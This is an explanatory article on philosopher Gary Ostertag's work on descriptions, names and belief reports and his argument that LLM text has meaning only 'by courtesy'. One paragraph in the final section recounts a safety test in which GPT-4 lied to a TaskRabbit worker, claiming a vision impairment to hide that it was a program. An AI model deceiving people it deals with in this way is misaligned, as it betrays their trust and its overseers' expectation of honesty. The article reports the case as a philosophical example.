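# Gary Ostertag: his philosophy of language and his writing on large language models

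## Who Gary Ostertag is and the ideas his work starts from

Gary Ostertag is a philosopher of language at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York (CUNY) and the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. For most of his career he has written about definite descriptions (phrases of the form "the F", such as "the tallest man in the room"), proper names, and sentences that report beliefs. His 1998 collection *Definite Descriptions* is a standard reader in the field. Since 2023 he has also written about large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, more text. In 2023 he argued that the text they produce has meaning only "by courtesy" of its readers, and in 2025 he criticized a well-known argument that the words in that text refer to things.

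Ostertag's specialty, descriptions, is relevant to LLMs because the disputes about them are old ones in the philosophy of language. Suppose an LLM writes "Columbus died in Valladolid". The sentence is grammatical and true. It is less clear whether anybody means it, or whether "Columbus" refers to the navigator or only looks like a word that does. Philosophers developed rival theories of meaning and reference for human speakers decades before anyone built an LLM.

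### Posts and affiliations

Ostertag took his first degree at the State University of New York (SUNY) college in Oneonta and a master's at SUNY Binghamton, according to Nassau Community College's *College Catalog 2019*. His doctorate is from the CUNY Graduate Center, where he wrote his dissertation under Stephen Schiffer, a leading theorist of meaning. Before teaching at CUNY and Nassau, he was a senior programmer at Information Builders, a New York software company, according to the author's note on Agenda Bookshop's page for *Meanings and Other Things*, a volume on Schiffer that Ostertag edited in 2016.

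When the 1998 reader appeared, he was a visiting scholar in philosophy at New York University, according to the blurb on AbeBooks. It is less clear when he started at Nassau Community College, a two-year SUNY college on Long Island. The college's catalogue lists him as the recipient of a SUNY Chancellor's Award for scholarship in 2007, so he was probably teaching there by then, and in 2019–20 it listed him as an associate professor of philosophy. The Saul Kripke Center's *Visitors and Affiliates* page lists him as professor and chair of the department. That entry is undated and seems to be out of date, because he was no longer on Nassau's faculty list by July 2024.

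Ostertag directed the Saul Kripke Center at CUNY from 2009 to 2014, and the Center's page lists him as an affiliated associate professor in the Graduate Center's doctoral programme. The Center opened in 2007 and houses the archives of Saul Kripke (1940–2022), the logician and philosopher who did most to overturn the older theory of names. As director, Ostertag oversaw the publication of two of Kripke's books, *Philosophical Troubles* and *Reference and Existence*, which the Center's *Books* page dates to 2011 and 2013.

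Ostertag's medical school affiliation first appears in the record with his work on LLMs. *Meaning by Courtesy*, a 2023 conference abstract, lists him at both the Department of Medical Education at Mount Sinai and the philosophy department at the Graduate Center. He also published a commentary under the same title in the *American Journal of Bioethics*. He is not known to have said why he turned to LLMs, so linking the move to his medical school post or his early job in software would be speculation. Philosophie.ch's *Gary Ostertag* page, which lists his publications from 1998 to 2022, includes nothing on LLMs. The closest entry is probably a 2019 review of *A Mark of the Mental*, Karen Neander's book on how brain states come to represent things.

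The texts themselves are better evidence that Ostertag approached LLMs with ideas he already knew. The 2023 abstract bases its argument on the notion of a communicative intention and cites the 1957 paper in which Paul Grice introduced it. *Language Models and Externalism* (Ostertag, 2025) examines whether a word's history determines what it refers to, a question Kripke did much to bring to philosophers' attention. The 1998 reader includes work by Grice, Kripke and Schiffer.

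### Reference, sentence meaning and speaker meaning

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. In "The cat sat on the refrigerator", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Language*, "the cat" refers to a particular animal and "the refrigerator" to a particular appliance. Whether the sentence is true depends largely on what those two phrases refer to. If "the cat" refers to nothing, it is hard to see how the sentence could be true.

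Reference concerns parts of sentences. For whole sentences, there is a further distinction between sentence meaning, which is what the words mean by the conventions of the language, and speaker meaning, which is what a person means by uttering a sentence on an occasion. For example, a host says to the last guest, "It's getting late." The sentence means that the hour is advancing, whoever says it. The host means that the guest should go home, which the guest could not learn from a dictionary or grammar.

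Sentence meaning can exist without speaker meaning. A child who copies out a line of Latin to practise handwriting means nothing by it, but most people would agree that the line still has its sentence meaning. It is harder to settle how much of our ordinary practice of interpreting a text (asking what its point is, trusting it, looking for a common thread) still applies when the text has sentence meaning but no speaker meaning.

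### Grice's analysis of 1957

In his paper "Meaning," Grice tried to explain what speaker meaning consists in. He first distinguished it from the meaning of natural signs, as in "Those spots mean measles." If the patient doesn't have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. But three rings on a bus conductor's bell can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor has miscounted and there are empty seats. Grice wanted to explain this second kind of meaning, which he called nonnatural, and he thought the explanation lay in the intentions of whoever produces the sign.

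Grice showed that meaning something takes more than intending to produce a belief in somebody. The speaker must also intend the audience to recognise that intention. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder intends the detective to believe that its owner is guilty, but he has not told the detective anything, and his scheme works only if the detective fails to notice it.

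Even that is not enough. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. He intends her to believe that John is dead, and he intends her to see that he intends it; nothing is hidden. Still, he has shown her that John is dead, which is different from telling her. The head would convince her whatever she thought of Herod's purposes. Grice's remedy was to require that recognition of the intention do some of the work in producing the belief. He stated the result in one sentence, which philosophers, Grice among them, later broke into clauses. A speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker produces it intending:

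1. that an audience respond in a certain way, typically by forming a belief;
2. that the audience recognise that the speaker intends this response;
3. that this recognition be at least part of the audience's reason for responding so.

A communicative intention is an intention to affect an audience by getting it to recognise that very intention. The host's remark about the hour fits all three clauses. The host wants the guest to believe that it is time to leave, wants the guest to recognise that this is the purpose of the remark, and relies on that recognition, since the late hour alone need not suggest that anyone should go. A host who quietly turns down the heating may also get the guest to leave, but this is not communication, because it does not rely on the guest recognising the host's intention.

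The analysis has had many critics. In 1965 John Searle objected with the example of an American soldier captured by Italian troops during the Second World War. The soldier recites the only German he remembers, a line of Goethe about the land where the lemon trees bloom, hoping that his captors will take him for a German. He seems to have the intentions that Grice lists, but it sounds wrong to say that by those words he meant "I am a German soldier". Searle concluded that what a person can mean by a sentence depends partly on what the sentence means by convention, and not on the person's intentions alone.

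Others hoped to do the opposite and derive sentence meaning from speaker meaning. On this view, roughly, "It's getting late" means what it does in English because English speakers regularly use it to mean that and rely on one another to do so. Schiffer's first book, *Meaning* (1972), launched a research programme along these lines. According to the publisher's description on Agenda Bookshop's page, he rejected the programme in *Remnants of Meaning* (1987) because he thought its theory of public language and the account of mental representation it required both rested on false presuppositions.

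Ostertag's teacher was one of the programme's founders and became one of its best-known critics. This matters for reading Ostertag on LLMs because someone can give up on reducing all meaning to intentions and still accept that ordinary conversation depends on communicative intentions much as Grice described them. The 2023 abstract cites only the 1957 paper for this point, and it discusses how readers interpret a text, not where the meanings of English words come from.

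### Two accounts of names

Communicative intentions do not obviously explain what connects a speaker's use of a name to the person named. A schoolchild can say something about Columbus, for example, even though he died in 1506 and no one the child knows ever met him.

On the older account, which philosophers trace to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a description connects the name to its bearer. The child associates the name with a phrase such as "the first European to reach America", and the name stands for whoever fits it. This explains how people can talk about the distant dead, since they only need to have the right description in mind. It also explains how someone can learn something from being told that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, since they may link each name with a different description. If a name did nothing except stand for its bearer, the discovery would seem no more informative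 than "Mark Twain was Mark Twain".

Kripke attacked this account in his 1970 lectures, which became the book *Naming and Necessity* (1980). In one of his examples, many people believe only one thing about Columbus, that he was the first European to land in America. This is very likely false, since Norse sailors landed there centuries earlier. These people clearly have a false belief about Columbus, but if the description fixed the reference, their belief would be about some Norseman. Kripke also pointed out that many speakers have no description that would single out the person they are referring to. Someone who can say only that Richard Feynman was a physicist "or something" can still refer to Feynman.

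Kripke replaced the description with a history. Somebody names a baby, the parents use the name with friends, and it spreads from one speaker to the next. A person at the far end of this chain refers to the baby while knowing little about him. What the name stands for depends on where the chain leads back to, which the speaker may not know. This is a form of externalism about reference, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam argued for a similar view of common nouns such as "water" a few years later.

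Kripke offered this as a better picture, not a finished theory, and he added that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If someone hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark, their use of "Napoleon" refers to the aardvark, even though its causal history leads back to the emperor. So the history in Kripke's picture includes people's intentions each time a name is passed on.

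In 1973 Gareth Evans described a case that is hard to explain even with the condition in place. "Madagascar" was apparently once a name, in some earlier form, for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report and applied it to the island. He presumably meant to use the name as his informants did, and the chain leads back to the mainland, but today the word refers to the island. Evans thought the explanation also had to include the beliefs and practices of later speakers. The description account kept some support, because the puzzle about Mark Twain remains and a name's history alone does not obviously solve it.

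### How an LLM produces text

A large language model is a program with billions of numerical settings. Training adjusts these settings until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Its developers then usually train it further to give the kinds of answers they want. To write, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the passage is complete.

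That description mentions neither an audience nor an intention for the audience to recognise. This doesn't show that an LLM has no intentions, since a description of a person's nerve cells firing wouldn't mention any either. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of training could produce intentions. The names in the text, however, have a history much like the one behind the schoolchild's use, because "Columbus" reached the program through the writings of people who used it for Columbus. But unlike the child, the program may not have formed an intention to keep using the word as those people did.

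## 1998 to 2022: descriptions, names and belief reports

On the older account of names, a description in the speaker's mind connects "Columbus" to Columbus. In 1905 Bertrand Russell argued that a description such as "the first European to reach America" does not stand for a particular person, although it looks like a long name. He grouped "the" with words like "every" and "no", and "no European" clearly does not stand for anyone.

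*Definite Descriptions* (Ostertag 1998) collects fifteen papers on whether Russell was right about definite descriptions, from Russell's own to a 1995 paper by Schiffer. Ostertag also wrote the book's long introduction.

### Russell's analysis

Russell took a sentence of the form "The F is G" to make three claims at once: there is at least one F, there is at most one F, and it is G. In symbols:

∃x (Fx & ∀y (Fy → y = x) & Gx)

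In words, there is something that is F, anything that is F is that same thing, and it is G. Nothing in the formula stands for a particular object the way a name does.

The advantage of Russell's analysis is clearest when nothing fits the description. "The present King of France is bald" is meaningful, although France has no king. If the phrase had to stand for a man, it would be hard to explain how the sentence could be meaningful, and some philosophers resorted to objects that do not exist. On Russell's analysis, the sentence is false because it includes the false claim that there is such a king. P. F. Strawson objected in 1950 that it is neither true nor false, since a speaker who utters it takes for granted that there is a king. Intuitions vary with the example. "The present King of France cleans my swimming pool", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* takes from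 Stephen Neale, seems plainly false.

Russell's present-day followers usually write his analysis of "The F is G" as [the x: Fx] Gx, which keeps "the F" together as a unit. The sentence is true when there is exactly one F and every F is G. "Every F is G" requires only the second condition, so "the" and "every" are closely related on this analysis. Ostertag argued in his introduction that Russell's theory matters today for different reasons than it did in 1905, partly because it fits easily into modern theories of grammar.

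### The man drinking a martini

At a party, someone looks at a man holding a martini glass and says, "The man drinking a martini is drunk." The glass contains water. The listener sees who the speaker has in mind, and the remark seems true if that man is drunk. But on Russell's analysis he is irrelevant. If the only person drinking a martini is another man, out of sight in the kitchen, the remark is true only if the man in the kitchen is drunk.

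Keith Donnellan used this example in 1966 to argue that descriptions have two uses. A detective who finds Smith's mutilated body and says "The murderer of Smith is insane" means whoever killed Smith. Donnellan called this use attributive and thought Russell's theory might well be right about it. The guest at the party uses the description referentially, to pick out a man already in view, and Donnellan thought Russell's theory failed here. Ostertag noted in a footnote that the Port-Royal grammarians had noticed the distinction in the seventeenth century.

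Ostertag sided with Russell, relying on the difference between what a speaker says and what the speaker means, as in the host's remark about the late hour. The guest at the party says that exactly one man is drinking a martini and that he is drunk, which may be false, but means that this particular man is drunk, which may be true.

Neale explained how a listener could get from one to the other. The guest is presumably trying to say something relevant and has some evidence for it. The evidence probably isn't general, since nobody deduces that whoever is drinking a martini must be drunk. A man nearby seems to fit the description, and the guest can see that the listener sees him. So the guest must be talking about him.

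Kripke had defended the same approach in 1977. If a community's "the" worked exactly as Russell described, its members would still use descriptions to point people out, so our doing so is no evidence that our "the" works differently. Names show the same pattern. Someone who sees Johnson raking leaves in the distance and takes him for Jones may say "Jones is really working up a sweat". The speaker means something about Johnson, and nobody concludes that "Jones" is ambiguous.

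I think this is the stronger half of the Russellian case, but it doesn't cover everything. Suppose that, unknown to the detective, several insane members of a cult killed Smith together. Many people are torn about whether the detective's remark is true. The detective had nobody particular in mind, so there is no separate thought about one person to explain why people are torn.

### The table covered with books

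Strawson's 1950 paper raised another problem, which Ostertag found harder. Someone in a dining room says, "The table is covered with books." On Russell's analysis the remark is false, because there is more than one table in the world, but people make true remarks of this kind every day.

The natural reply is that "the table" is short for "the table in this room" or something similar. Howard Wettstein and Schiffer both objected, in papers that Ostertag reprinted, that it could equally be short for "the table in front of us" or "the table we eat at", and that there is usually no reason to think speaker and listener would choose the same phrase. A Russellian can reply that this does not matter, because the remark is indeterminate between many complete propositions.

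Zvolenszky (2007), in *Incomplete Descriptions, Incomplete Quantified Expressions*, gives a good reason to keep Russell's analysis rather than treat "the table" as referring to a particular table. Someone looking at a sketch of a friend's future apartment says, "The table will get lots of light." The friend has not chosen a table, and the carpenter may not have built it yet, so the phrase has nothing to refer to. Phrases without "the" also depend on context. A dog owner who reports that every bowl is empty is not talking about every bowl in the world. Any theory of language has to explain how context narrows down "every bowl", and Russellians can hope that the same explanation will work for "the table".

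Ostertag was still pessimistic in 1998. He accepted that what a description contributes to a sentence depends on the context, but wrote that we are then "no longer in possession of an account" of how the meaning of "the F" comes from the meanings of its words. This is a serious worry because people understand sentences they have never heard before, and the usual explanation is that they know the words and how to combine them. If context supplies part of the meaning of "the table", that explanation is incomplete.

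### What the reviewers thought

In *The Denoting Reader*, a review from McMaster University's Russell Research Centre, Nicholas Griffin noticed that the two Russellian defences are in tension, and wrote that "it is difficult to allow the Russellian to have it both ways." For the martini, Russellians apply the analysis to what the speaker said and allow that the speaker meant something else. For the table, they apply it to what the speaker meant, because what the speaker said is literally false.

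A Russellian can avoid the problem by holding that context helps to determine what the speaker says, as well as what the speaker means. The analysis then applies to what is said in both cases. Griffin does not discuss this view, but according to Zvolenszky, most philosophers who wrote on the problem favoured some version of it. However, it again raises Ostertag's worry about how the words and the context combine.

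Griffin also disagreed with Ostertag about history. On the standard story, the Russell of *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903) believed that every meaningful referring phrase stands for something, existent or not, and needed the theory of descriptions to give up that belief. Ostertag agreed that Russell had held the belief, but not that he needed the theory to give it up. He pointed to an article, written some months before Russell arrived at the theory, in which Russell had already stopped accepting nonexistent things. He suggested that Russell had changed his mind after discovering Frege's distinction between sense and reference. Griffin replied that Russell knew of that distinction before the *Principles* came out, and described it there as roughly equivalent to one of his own. In Griffin's view, Russell never believed that every such phrase stands for something. I think Griffin has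 the stronger case, at least about Frege, since the remark is in the *Principles* itself.

Anne Bezuidenhout reviewed the book for a linguists' mailing list in *Ostertag: Definite Descriptions* (1998). She thought its main shortcoming was that every paper was by a philosopher. Linguists had studied much more than Donnellan's distinction. For example, they had compared "the" with "a" and asked how a speaker's choice between them depends on what the audience already knows. Bezuidenhout worried that the book would leave students thinking this work was marginal. She also noted that Ostertag's introduction did not discuss recent rivals to his Gricean answer, though there were references to some of them in the footnotes.

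Both reviewers also noted a misprint on page 24. Despite their complaints, both praised the book. Bezuidenhout called it "unsurpassed" for a mainstream course on the subject, and Griffin thought it the best way to catch up with the debate.

### What a speaker has to intend

By 2005 Ostertag was more hopeful that Russell's theory could handle descriptions like "the table". In "Has the Problem of Incompleteness Rested on a Mistake?", he and Ray Buchanan considered a remark like "The book is overdue", made when there is clearly more than one book. The speaker might mean the book in your briefcase, or the book you borrowed last month. Critics of Russell had argued that nothing in the context or the speaker's intentions settles which. Buchanan and Ostertag agreed, but denied that this was an objection to Russell's theory.

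They argued that this is an objection only if the listener has to identify the one proposition the speaker intended. They thought the listener doesn't have to, because the speaker does not intend any one of the candidates in particular. A listener who goes and returns the right book has fully understood.

This is plausible as a description of ordinary talk, but it poses a problem for Grice's analysis of meaning, on which a speaker intends to produce a particular response, typically a belief. Martin Schlombs, in *How to Be a Gricean Russellian*, explains why a Gricean cannot simply insist that the speaker has one proposition in mind. People can intend only what they think possible. Someone who says "The beer is cold" at a conference might mean, for example, the beer in this fridge, the beer on its top shelf or the beer from the corner shop, and cannot reasonably expect a listener to identify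 exactly one of these.

In 2010 Buchanan proposed that what such a speaker means is a type of proposition, with a gap where the missing phrase would go. Communication succeeds if the listener fills the gap in any acceptable way. Schlombs objects that Buchanan did not adequately explain what makes a filling acceptable. It can't be that the filling is on a list in the speaker's head, because a speaker who lacks the concept of a bungalow may still be understood by a listener who thinks of the beer in the bungalow.

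The joint paper also seems to leave part of the 1998 worry unanswered. The point that listeners can manage without a unique proposition is about communication, and it does not obviously explain how the meaning of "the book" depends on the meanings of "the" and "book".

### Belief reports

Ostertag's other main subject in these years was belief reports, such as "Lois believes that Superman flies". Here "Russellian" refers to a different view, that the words after "believes" stand for a proposition made up of objects and properties. Rinner (2020), in *Naive Russellians and Schiffer's Puzzle*, sets out the simplest version, which Nathan Salmon and David Braun defend. On this version, a name contributes only its bearer to the proposition, so "Superman flies" expresses the pairing of Superman with flying. A belief report is true if and only if the person believes the proposition that the words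 after "believes" stand for.

But Superman is Clark Kent, so "Kent flies" expresses the same proposition. It follows that Lois believes that Kent flies, which nearly everybody would deny. Defenders of the naive theory have a familiar reply. They say the report "Lois believes that Kent flies" is true, but whoever makes it falsely suggests that Lois would accept the sentence "Kent flies" and act accordingly, for instance by staying calm if Kent left her apartment through the window. On their view, we mistake this false suggestion for what the speaker said.

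Ostertag had used the same distinction to explain the martini example, but in his papers on belief reports he argued that it would not work for them.

"A Puzzle about Disbelief" (2005) is about negative reports. "Lois believes that Superman flies" and "Lois doesn't believe that Kent flies" seem consistent, and a well-informed person might well assert both. On the naive theory the second is the negation of the first, so that person has contradicted himself. Ostertag granted for the sake of argument that what a report suggests might explain why "Lois believes that Kent flies" sounds false, but he argued that no such explanation is available for the negative report.

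Ostertag also criticized the hidden-indexical theory, a rival that Schiffer had developed. On that theory, a belief report tacitly refers to a way of thinking. The report about Superman is true because Lois believes he can fly when she thinks of him as the hero in the cape, and the report about Kent is false because she doesn't believe it when she thinks of him as the reporter in glasses. The theory fits our intuitions about the simple cases much better, but he argued that it too fails to explain how the speaker avoids contradiction.

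Ostertag (2009), in *A problem for Russellian theories of belief*, made the difficulty sharper with a pair of reports about a whole group of people:

1. Everyone who has read *Middlemarch* believes that George Eliot was intellectually gifted.
2. Everyone who has read *Middlemarch* believes that Mary Ann Evans was intellectually gifted.

"George Eliot" was Mary Ann Evans's pen name. Even if speaker and audience both know this, it seems that someone could truthfully assert a belief report that uses "George Eliot" and reject the same report with "Mary Ann Evans" in its place.

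Eliot's readers do not all share a single way of thinking of her, so the hidden-indexical theorist has to appeal to a general kind of way of thinking, such as thinking of her as the author called "George Eliot". But Jones has read the book and forgotten who wrote it. He still believes that Eliot was gifted, though he thinks of her in some other way, perhaps as whoever wrote that long novel about a provincial town. For the report about Eliot to be true of every reader, including Jones, the kind must be so broad that any way of thinking of her counts. The report about Evans is then true as well, so the two reports no longer differ in truth value.

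The theorist might reply that the report was never meant to cover forgetful readers. Ostertag answered by adding "including Jones" to both sentences. Even then, only the first seems true.

Jones is a problem for the naive theory too. If the report about Eliot suggests that every reader would accept the sentence "George Eliot was intellectually gifted", the suggestion is false, because Jones might not accept it. Both reports then carry false suggestions, and it is unclear why only one of them sounds wrong.

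Ostertag did not conclude that the Russellian view of propositions was false, because a purely psychological explanation remained. Along lines that Braun had proposed, people might simply react differently to two sentences with the same content, even when they know that the two names belong to one person. This explanation has the advantage of also applying outside belief reports. For example, Jennifer Saul's sentence "Superman was more successful with women than Clark Kent" sounds true even to people who know that Superman is Clark Kent. Ostertag found this option attractive but thought it had a drawback. The Russellian would have to stop trying to show how a rational and well-informed speaker can report such apparent facts without inconsistency.

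### Gödel and Schmidt

Kripke's best-known example against the description theory of names is about the logician Kurt Gödel. Most people who have heard of Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that a man named Schmidt had really done the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. If that description fixed the reference of the name, people who say "Gödel" would be talking about Schmidt, which Kripke thought was obviously false.

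*Semantics, cross-cultural style* (2004), by Machery, Mallon and colleagues, tested how widely people share this reaction. The psychologist Richard Nisbett and others had found that East Asians are more inclined to classify things by similarity, and Westerners more inclined to look at causes. Since Kripke's picture of names relies on a causal history, Machery and colleagues predicted that Westerners would be more likely to agree with him.

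They gave four stories in English to students at Rutgers University and the University of Hong Kong. After exclusions, the samples contained 31 Westerners and 41 Chinese. Two stories followed the Gödel case. In one, a student called John has heard nothing about Gödel except that he proved the theorem, and the question was whether John, when he uses the name, is talking about the person who made the discovery or the person who stole the credit. Participants got a point each time they chose the thief, as Kripke would. The Westerners averaged 1.13 out of 2 and the Chinese 0.63, a statistically significant difference.

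The other two stories followed Kripke's example of the prophet Jonah, in which the biblical description may fit nobody even though the legend is based on a real man. The averages for these stories were 1.23 and 1.32, which did not differ significantly.

Both samples were small, but an earlier pilot with different versions of the Gödel story had given a similar result. Participants within each group also disagreed a good deal. The Westerners gave Kripke's answer only a little more than half the time, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that answer is obvious.

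In *The 'Gödel' effect*, Ostertag (2013) made two objections. One was that the differences Nisbett had identified do not explain the answers. This seems right to me, because a habit of grouping things by similarity has little obvious connection to an opinion about whom John is talking about. If the habit were responsible, we might also expect it to affect answers to the Jonah stories, although Machery and colleagues suggested that those stories may have been too long and complicated to give clear results.

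Ostertag's other objection was that the prediction makes sense only if Kripke used the Gödel case both to refute the description theory and to establish a causal one. Ostertag argued that Kripke intended only the refutation, and for that it is enough to judge that John is not talking about Schmidt. People can make this judgment without any view about what connects the name to Gödel, so there is no particular reason to expect those who think more about causes to make it more often.

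These objections concern the explanation of the scores and the reasons for expecting them, not the scores themselves. Many participants did say that John was talking about Schmidt, and anyone who relies on the Gödel case still has to explain why. Later online studies with more than 2,000 Mandarin speakers again found a robust cultural difference on the Gödel case, but no consistent one on Jonah-style cases.

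Michael Devitt and Nicolas Porot argued in 2018 that experimenters should test how people use names rather than survey their opinions about reference, and their own results counted heavily against the classical description theories, according to the abstract on PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for Ostertag's paper. In 2023 Devitt called the cultural variation a red herring. He cited experiments by Jincai Li which suggest that Chinese participants may agree with a character's false statement because the mistake is not her fault, or out of social conformity.

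### Propositions and Constance Jones

Ostertag's remaining work before 2023 is mostly about propositions and the history of logic. He wrote the introduction and a chapter, "Propositional Platitudes", for the 2016 volume on Schiffer. Philosophie.ch also lists papers from 2013 and 2019 on what holds a proposition together and on how structured propositions relate to predication. He wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on E. E. Constance Jones (1848–1922), a Cambridge logician, and in 2022 published a chapter on her views about identity and predication. Jones worked on how a true identity statement can be informative. Theories of names face the same puzzle with statements like "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens".

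## 2023 to 2024: the argument that LLM text has meaning only "by courtesy"

Ostertag's first work on LLMs was a response to AUTOGEN, a set of models that Porsdam Mann, Earp and three colleagues made in 2023. They fine-tuned OpenAI's LLM GPT-3 on scholars' published papers, meaning that they trained the existing model further on a small set of texts. They trained three models, each on one team member's papers, and a fourth on the papers of all three members. Given the title and abstract of a real or hypothetical research paper, a model drafted the introduction. The team judged informally that the drafts varied more in quality than ordinary GPT-3's, but that many were better. They also thought the models could help scholars generate ideas.

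The *American Journal of Bioethics* published the AUTOGEN paper with a set of short commentaries, including one by Ostertag. He presented the conference version of his commentary in September 2023 at RoMedINF, a medical informatics meeting.

### The argument

In the conference abstract, Ostertag argued roughly as follows:

1. Readers ordinarily interpret a text as the work of an agent with communicative intentions, in Grice's sense.
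2. An LLM is not such an agent.
3. So ordinary interpretation breaks down for LLM text, and with it the notion of coherence, which depends on interpretation.
4. Readers still assume by default that somebody wrote the text in good faith. They take its claims to be true and expect them to fit together.
5. For LLM text this assumption is a mistake, and falsehoods and inconsistencies can slip past anyone who relies on it.
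6. The use of LLMs to write articles for scientific journals is therefore alarming, whatever one thinks of their use in commercial publishing.

The phrase "by courtesy" presumably means what it does in "courtesy title". A duke's younger son is a lord because people agree to call him one, and on Ostertag's view, a generated sentence has a meaning because readers agree to give it one.

The warning about journals is easier to accept than the premises about meaning, and does not obviously depend on them. A dishonest researcher who invents references also exploits readers' trust, despite having the communicative intentions that Grice requires for meaning. GPT-3 often produced false statements, so trusting it would have been risky even if it had meant them.

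The warning is also hard to reconcile with the claim about meaning. Marks with no content can't be false or contradict each other. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, illustrate the problem with a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised lines that were not in her essay. Anyone who complains that it made up the quotations is treating its sentences as claims about what she wrote.

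Ostertag could answer that a generated sentence is false on the reading that people naturally give it. Even if readers supply the meaning, that meaning can mislead them. This seems reasonable, but it implies that the text's interpretation is settled enough for people to check it against the facts.

### The automated email

Plenty of text is clearly meaningful even though nobody typed it for the occasion. Ostertag's example was an automated email acknowledging receipt of a message. *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, Porsdam Mann and colleagues' 2024 reply to the commentaries, reports his explanation that the email is directly linked to the psychological state of a person who speaks the language and intends to communicate. Somebody presumably once typed "We have received your message", intending every future recipient to believe it. Ostertag wrote that "nothing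 analogous happens in LLMs".

The AUTOGEN team added more examples, including weather reports, parcel alerts and software that writes up medical results. These do little to weaken his argument. As Stone and Stojnić explain, engineers build such systems so that their wording accurately reflects the input data. For example, somebody decided which figures from a weather simulation should be reported as "heavy rain". A chatbot generally has no such data to report, and no designer decided that a given sentence should express a given fact.

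However, *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals to designers' intentions to argue that an LLM's output can have meaning and a truth-value. Such intentions can be quite general. The author of a bank's form letter, for example, never met the customers it addresses as "you". But that author knew what kind of information each customer would receive, whereas OpenAI's engineers do not know what ChatGPT will output about Columbus. They may well intend it to produce true English sentences, which is much less specific than intending a reader to believe that Columbus died in Valladolid.

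A more direct challenge is that LLMs might have communicative intentions of their own. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a safety test in which GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, had access to TaskRabbit, a website for hiring freelancers. The model asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to write out its reasoning, the model wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

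Lies normally satisfy Grice's three conditions, so if the model had intentions, they might have been of the right kind. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have such intentions, because training rewards particular pieces of text and not the communication of a particular proposition. A model might, for example, learn to favour answers that begin with "yes". This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because people have communicative intentions even though natural selection didn't reward our ancestors for conveying propositions as such.

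### The AUTOGEN team's reply

Porsdam Mann and colleagues accepted that a writer's intention is relevant to what a text means, but argued that the text can also have a literal meaning, or one that comes from its context or function. Young children make meaningful statements without consciously intending to convey anything. Under international law, a treaty's interpretation depends on the ordinary meaning of its terms and how the parties have since applied it, as well as on what the drafters intended.

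These examples vary in strength. Grice's intentions need not be conscious, so the children are not much of a problem for Ostertag. The treaty shows that a text's meaning can come to differ from what its drafters intended, but people still wrote it with intentions. Diagnostic software is a stronger example, because its printout would be informative even if nobody had intended anything by it. But it would be informative in the way that measles spots are, because it varies with the patient's condition, and Grice set that kind of meaning aside. The appeal to literal meaning is much harder to dismiss.

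The team also pointed out that LLMs learn from a huge amount of text, much of it by people who meant what they wrote. By picking up the patterns in this text, the models gain a form of linguistic knowledge. This explains why their output is fluent and usually sensible, but not how anyone comes to mean it. Similarly, pasting together pieces of sincere love letters does not make the resulting letter sincere.

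Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make a related point about photocopies. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, even though the copier intends nothing, because it preserves what Carson wrote. But an LLM can produce sentences that appear nowhere in its training data, so there may be no original whose meaning it can preserve.

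The team considered their reply about the user the most important. They had proposed AUTOGEN for "co-creation", in which a person checks and edits the drafts. They argued that even an editor who changes nothing takes responsibility for the text by approving it, and that, in Ostertag's terms, this vetting gives the text the editor's own communicative intent.

They had done this themselves. Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote their summary of another commentary, as they revealed a few paragraphs later. They also had an AUTOGEN model write their closing sentence and endorsed its conclusion. A reader who reached the summary before the disclosure would have trusted it in the way that worried Ostertag. That trust was probably not misplaced, since the team had checked the summary and thought it fair.

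This reply works well for text that somebody has carefully vetted, and Ostertag could accept most of it. People often sign letters that an assistant drafted, and they mean what the letters say. But on this view nobody meant the draft before it was vetted, and the reply depends on editors being careful. An editor is also a reader, and may well trust a fluent draft too much.

Vetting also seems to require that the draft already has some meaning. To check a sentence about a drug's side effects, an editor has to know what claim it makes. The simpler explanation of how she knows is that the sentence already means something in English, though Ostertag might say she is working out what she herself would mean by it.

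### Whether the sentences still have a meaning

LLM text, like the child's line of Latin, could have sentence meaning even if nobody means anything by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who thank Ostertag for discussion, argue that it lacks even literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye start with ambiguous words. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention settles which meaning "bat" has, even though no listener would guess it. They argue that when an LLM produces the same sentence, there is no intention to settle which meaning the word has.

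Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the argument to all words. Any string of marks could mean anything in some possible language, so something has to connect each use to a particular set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. They think that only the speaker's attitudes can make this connection. These attitudes can be implicit, so the theory does not require small children to have thoughts about linguistic conventions.

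If this is right, it is puzzling that people learn so much from chatbots. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example adapted from Putnam. An ant crawling across the sand happens to leave a trail that looks like an English sentence. A passer-by will automatically read it, in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning", and it can be useful. Someone who asks an LLM whether any mammals can fly, and gets an answer about bats, will take "bat" to stand for the animal because the other reading would be irrelevant and false. Theirs is probably the fullest account of how meaning "by courtesy" might work.

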